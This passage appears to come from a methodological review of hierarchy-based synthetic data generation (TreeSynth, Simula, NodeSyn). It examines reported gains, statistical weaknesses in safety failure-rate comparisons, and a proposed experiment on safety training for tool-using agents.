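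The first version of the paper reports maximum gains of 45.2% in diversity and 17.6% in task performance. The 45.2% matches the drop in average similarity between items on SimpleToM, from 0.42 with temperature sampling to 0.23 with TreeSynth. Similarity was also lower with TreeSynth than in human-written data, by 12.5% on GSM8K, 25% on MATH and 34.5% on programming.

The 17.6% matches the difference of 17.6 percentage points between Qwen's GSM8K scores with human-written data (68.8) and with TreeSynth (86.4). The difference on MATH was larger, at 19.2 points. Human-written data was a weak baseline there, since training on it lowered Qwen's score from 54.4 to 47.7. Training on data from temperature sampling raised the score to 62.8, even though those problems were more alike than the human-written ones. Part of the gain over human-written data therefore probably comes from the answers to the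 synthetic problems, which GPT-4o wrote.

In the published version, Wang and colleagues say the average gain reaches 10%. The scores below are averages over the four mathematics and programming tests, and the training sets were the same size as the human-written ones.

| Generator | Trained model | Human-written data | Temperature sampling | Best alternative | TreeSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
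| GPT-4o | Llama | 41.9 | 42.5 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 61.8 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama | 41.9 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 61.8 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama | 41.9 | 44.7 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen | 61.8 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 73.4 |

Temperature sampling gives the cleanest comparison, because its prompts differ from TreeSynth's only in the description of the leaf. TreeSynth beat it by 3.2 to 8.0 points (5.6 on average) and beat the best alternative in each row by 1.9 to 5.6 points (3.5 on average). The paper reports no margins of error, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, but TreeSynth came first in all six rows.

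The tree can matter more in larger datasets. With Llama 3.3 as the generator, the smaller Llama scored 68.8 on GSM8K after training on 1,000 TreeSynth problems and 77.8 after 100,000. With temperature sampling, the same increase in data raised the score only from 53.2 to 56.8.

These gains don't require a complete tree. The GSM8K tree has about 52,700 leaves, and a training set of about 7,500 problems can cover at most 14% of them. The MATH tree has about 15,800 leaves, of which a set that size can cover at most 47%. The models might therefore have scored about as well if a tenth of the leaves had been missing. This is less reassuring for safety data, because a mathematics score averages over many topics, while a single risk missing from the tree can lead to serious harm even if the average is good.

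### Rebalancing an uneven dataset

The published TreeSynth paper also comes closest to testing branch imbalance. A model sorted existing SimpleToM stories into the leaves of a tree. If a leaf had more than ten stories, the program removed some at random, and if it had fewer, TreeSynth wrote new ones. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 86.8% for the stories from temperature sampling, and from 85.7% to 88.6% for those from Persona Hub. Stories originally written from the tree gave 88.0%.

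Rebalancing changed the source of the stories as well as their distribution. If the original stories had filled only a fifth of the leaves, they could make up at most a fifth of the balanced set, and TreeSynth would have written the rest. In that case, the improvement may come largely from replacing the old stories with better ones. A cleaner test would draw two sets of equal size from TreeSynth's own stories, one spread evenly over the leaves and the other as uneven as the temperature-sampling set.

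### Depth, varied prompts and a critic in Simula

Davidson and colleagues tested how much of a hierarchy to use. They made detailed hierarchies for each subject, then generated data with five versions of Simula:

| Version | Levels used | Varied prompts | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Top level only | No | No |
| Local | Top level only | Yes | No |
| Global | All | No | No |
| Local + Global | All | Yes | No |
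| Full system | All | Yes | Yes |

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 512,000 items per dataset and trained Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, on the data. They tested it on law exams, GSM8K, exam questions in several languages and two tasks about cyber threats. They trained the small model ten times for each version and data size, so chance affects these results less than it affects TreeSynth's.

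Using all the levels didn't always help. On the law exams, the Global version did no better than the baseline, and on GSM8K it improved slightly less as the data grew. Using all the levels was more useful for the cyber tasks. On multiple-choice questions about threats, the Local version stopped improving earlier than the versions that used all levels. On a task that assigns software flaws to categories, the Local version was significantly weaker with 4,000 and 16,000 items.

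Combining depth with varied prompts improved the results on every dataset and at every size. Using all levels of the hierarchy made the dataset as a whole more diverse, and varying the prompts made the most similar items less alike. A deep risk hierarchy that uses the same prompt for every leaf could therefore still produce repetitive tasks.

The varied prompts also made the data harder, because a model rewrote half of them to be more complex. On GSM8K, harder problems alone improved accuracy by 10% over easier ones at 64,000 items. On the law exams, only the easier items improved the small model as the data grew, probably because Gemini answered only 57% of the exam questions correctly. This may also be why depth didn't help there, if narrower topics led to more questions that Gemini couldn't answer reliably. A generator could have the same problem with narrow leaves in a specialised risk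 category.

The critic in these runs checked finished items, not categories. It rejected 2% of the multiple-choice questions about threats, 3% of the multilingual exam questions, 9% of the software flaws, 9% of the GSM8K problems and 61% of the law questions. If the builder discards every rejected item, it has to write about 2.6 law questions for each one it keeps. The critic didn't lower the results on any dataset, but Davidson and colleagues single out only the multilingual questions for a significant improvement, even though the critic rejected just 3% of them. The share of rejected items is therefore a poor guide to how much a critic helps.

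All five versions drew on the same hierarchies, so the experiment can't show how much harm drifted, duplicate or missing nodes do. Simula's data covered more of these hierarchies than the real exam data did, but that measure leaves out any topic that appears in the real exams and not in Simula's hierarchy, as with AART's keywords. The comparison also used equal numbers of items rather than equal numbers of model calls. The baseline needed as little as a fifth of the model calls per item, so the same number of calls could have produced a baseline dataset up to five times as large.

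### Failure rates at two depths

In NodeSyn, Rashid and colleagues wrote one set of safety questions from the first two levels of their hierarchy and another from all three. They put both sets to four chat models and had another model rate the answers. With the third level, the average failure rate rose from 24.86% to 29.78% on medical advice and from 13.76% to 16.47% on self-harm. Every model failed more often on both subjects, by 0.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

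The researchers conclude that the third level is necessary. The models did fail more often on the queries it produced, but a higher failure rate doesn't mean the queries cover more risks. Suppose a category has ten subtypes, and a model fails on 50% of the queries about one subtype and 10% of the queries about each of the others. A test with equal numbers of queries from all ten gives a failure rate of 14%. A test of only the hardest subtype gives 50%, although it leaves out the other nine.

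Drift is another possible cause because of how failure is defined. A medical answer passes if it has a disclaimer about the model's role, even if it then gives specific treatment instructions, and fails otherwise. Queries about "malpractice liability" and "emergency medical protocols" produced most of the failures. Malpractice liability is a legal subject, and an answer about it without a medical disclaimer may do no harm. If the third level led to more queries of this kind, the failure rate would rise because the queries had drifted away from medical advice.

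The self-harm scores have a similar problem. An answer can count as risky because it gives no sources of help. Some queries were written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals, and for one model these were among the queries that contributed most to the failures. A factual answer to a clinician could therefore fail for leaving out advice meant for a person in distress.

The two sets also differed in more than depth. The third-level terms came from a model fine-tuned on expert examples, so the longer path added expert knowledge. It also added another specific detail to each prompt, which could make a query harder even if the detail had nothing to do with a subtype. Two more sets would help separate these causes: one with third-level terms from the untuned model, and one with two levels plus an unrelated detail.

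The published p-values of 0.0027 and 0.0076 overstate the statistical evidence. The percentages and p-values are consistent with 348 two-level and 288 three-level queries on medical advice, and 416 two-level and 718 three-level queries on self-harm, with all four models answering each query. The tests treat the four answers to a query as independent, but a query that makes one model fail probably often makes others fail too. If the models always failed together, the p-values would be about 0.08 and 0.11. The real values should lie between these and the published ones.

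Rating errors add further uncertainty. Human reviewers found errors in 60 of 700 cases (8.6%), a larger figure than either average rise. These errors would matter little if they were equally common in both sets, but they could distort the comparison if the three-level queries were harder to rate.

### The missing experiment for agents

No published experiment appears to have trained tool-using agents on equal amounts of safety data from different hierarchies, or from balanced and unbalanced branches, and compared the results. AgentAlign and SafeAgent each used a single set of categories, although SafeAgent also tested the effect of leaving out two risk types.

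A direct experiment could train the same agent on five datasets of 3,000 tasks each:

| Dataset | Hierarchy | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None, only the root's definition | B | Whether the hierarchy helps at all |
| B | Model-made, equal tasks per leaf | – | – |
| C | Same as B, equal tasks per branch | B | Branch imbalance |
| D | B after people remove drifted nodes and merge duplicates | B | Drift and duplication |
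| E | D with missing nodes added by people | D | Omission |

The researchers should keep the tools, the generator and the model that writes the good responses the same throughout. A single model-made hierarchy might be unusually good or bad, so they should generate several and train on each more than once. To separate the effects of drift and duplication, they could split D into two datasets, one with only drift repaired and the other with only duplication repaired.

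People should write the test tasks from their own list of subtypes, before reading any of the hierarchies. Some tasks should use tools that don't appear in the training data, and others should be harmless counterparts.

An overall score could easily hide the effect of an omission. Suppose the subtypes found only in E make up a tenth of the test, and training on E instead of D lowers the rate of unsafe actions on them from 40% to 20%. The overall rate would then fall by just 2 points, say from 20% to 18%. By the usual formula for two separate samples, researchers would need about 6,000 test tasks per agent to detect that fall reliably, but only about 80 tasks on the added subtypes to detect the fall from 40% to 20%. They should therefore write at least 80 such tasks and score them separately. If agents trained on D did as well on those tasks as agents trained on E, safe behaviour would have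 carried over to the missing subtypes, and gaps in a hierarchy would matter less for training than for testing.
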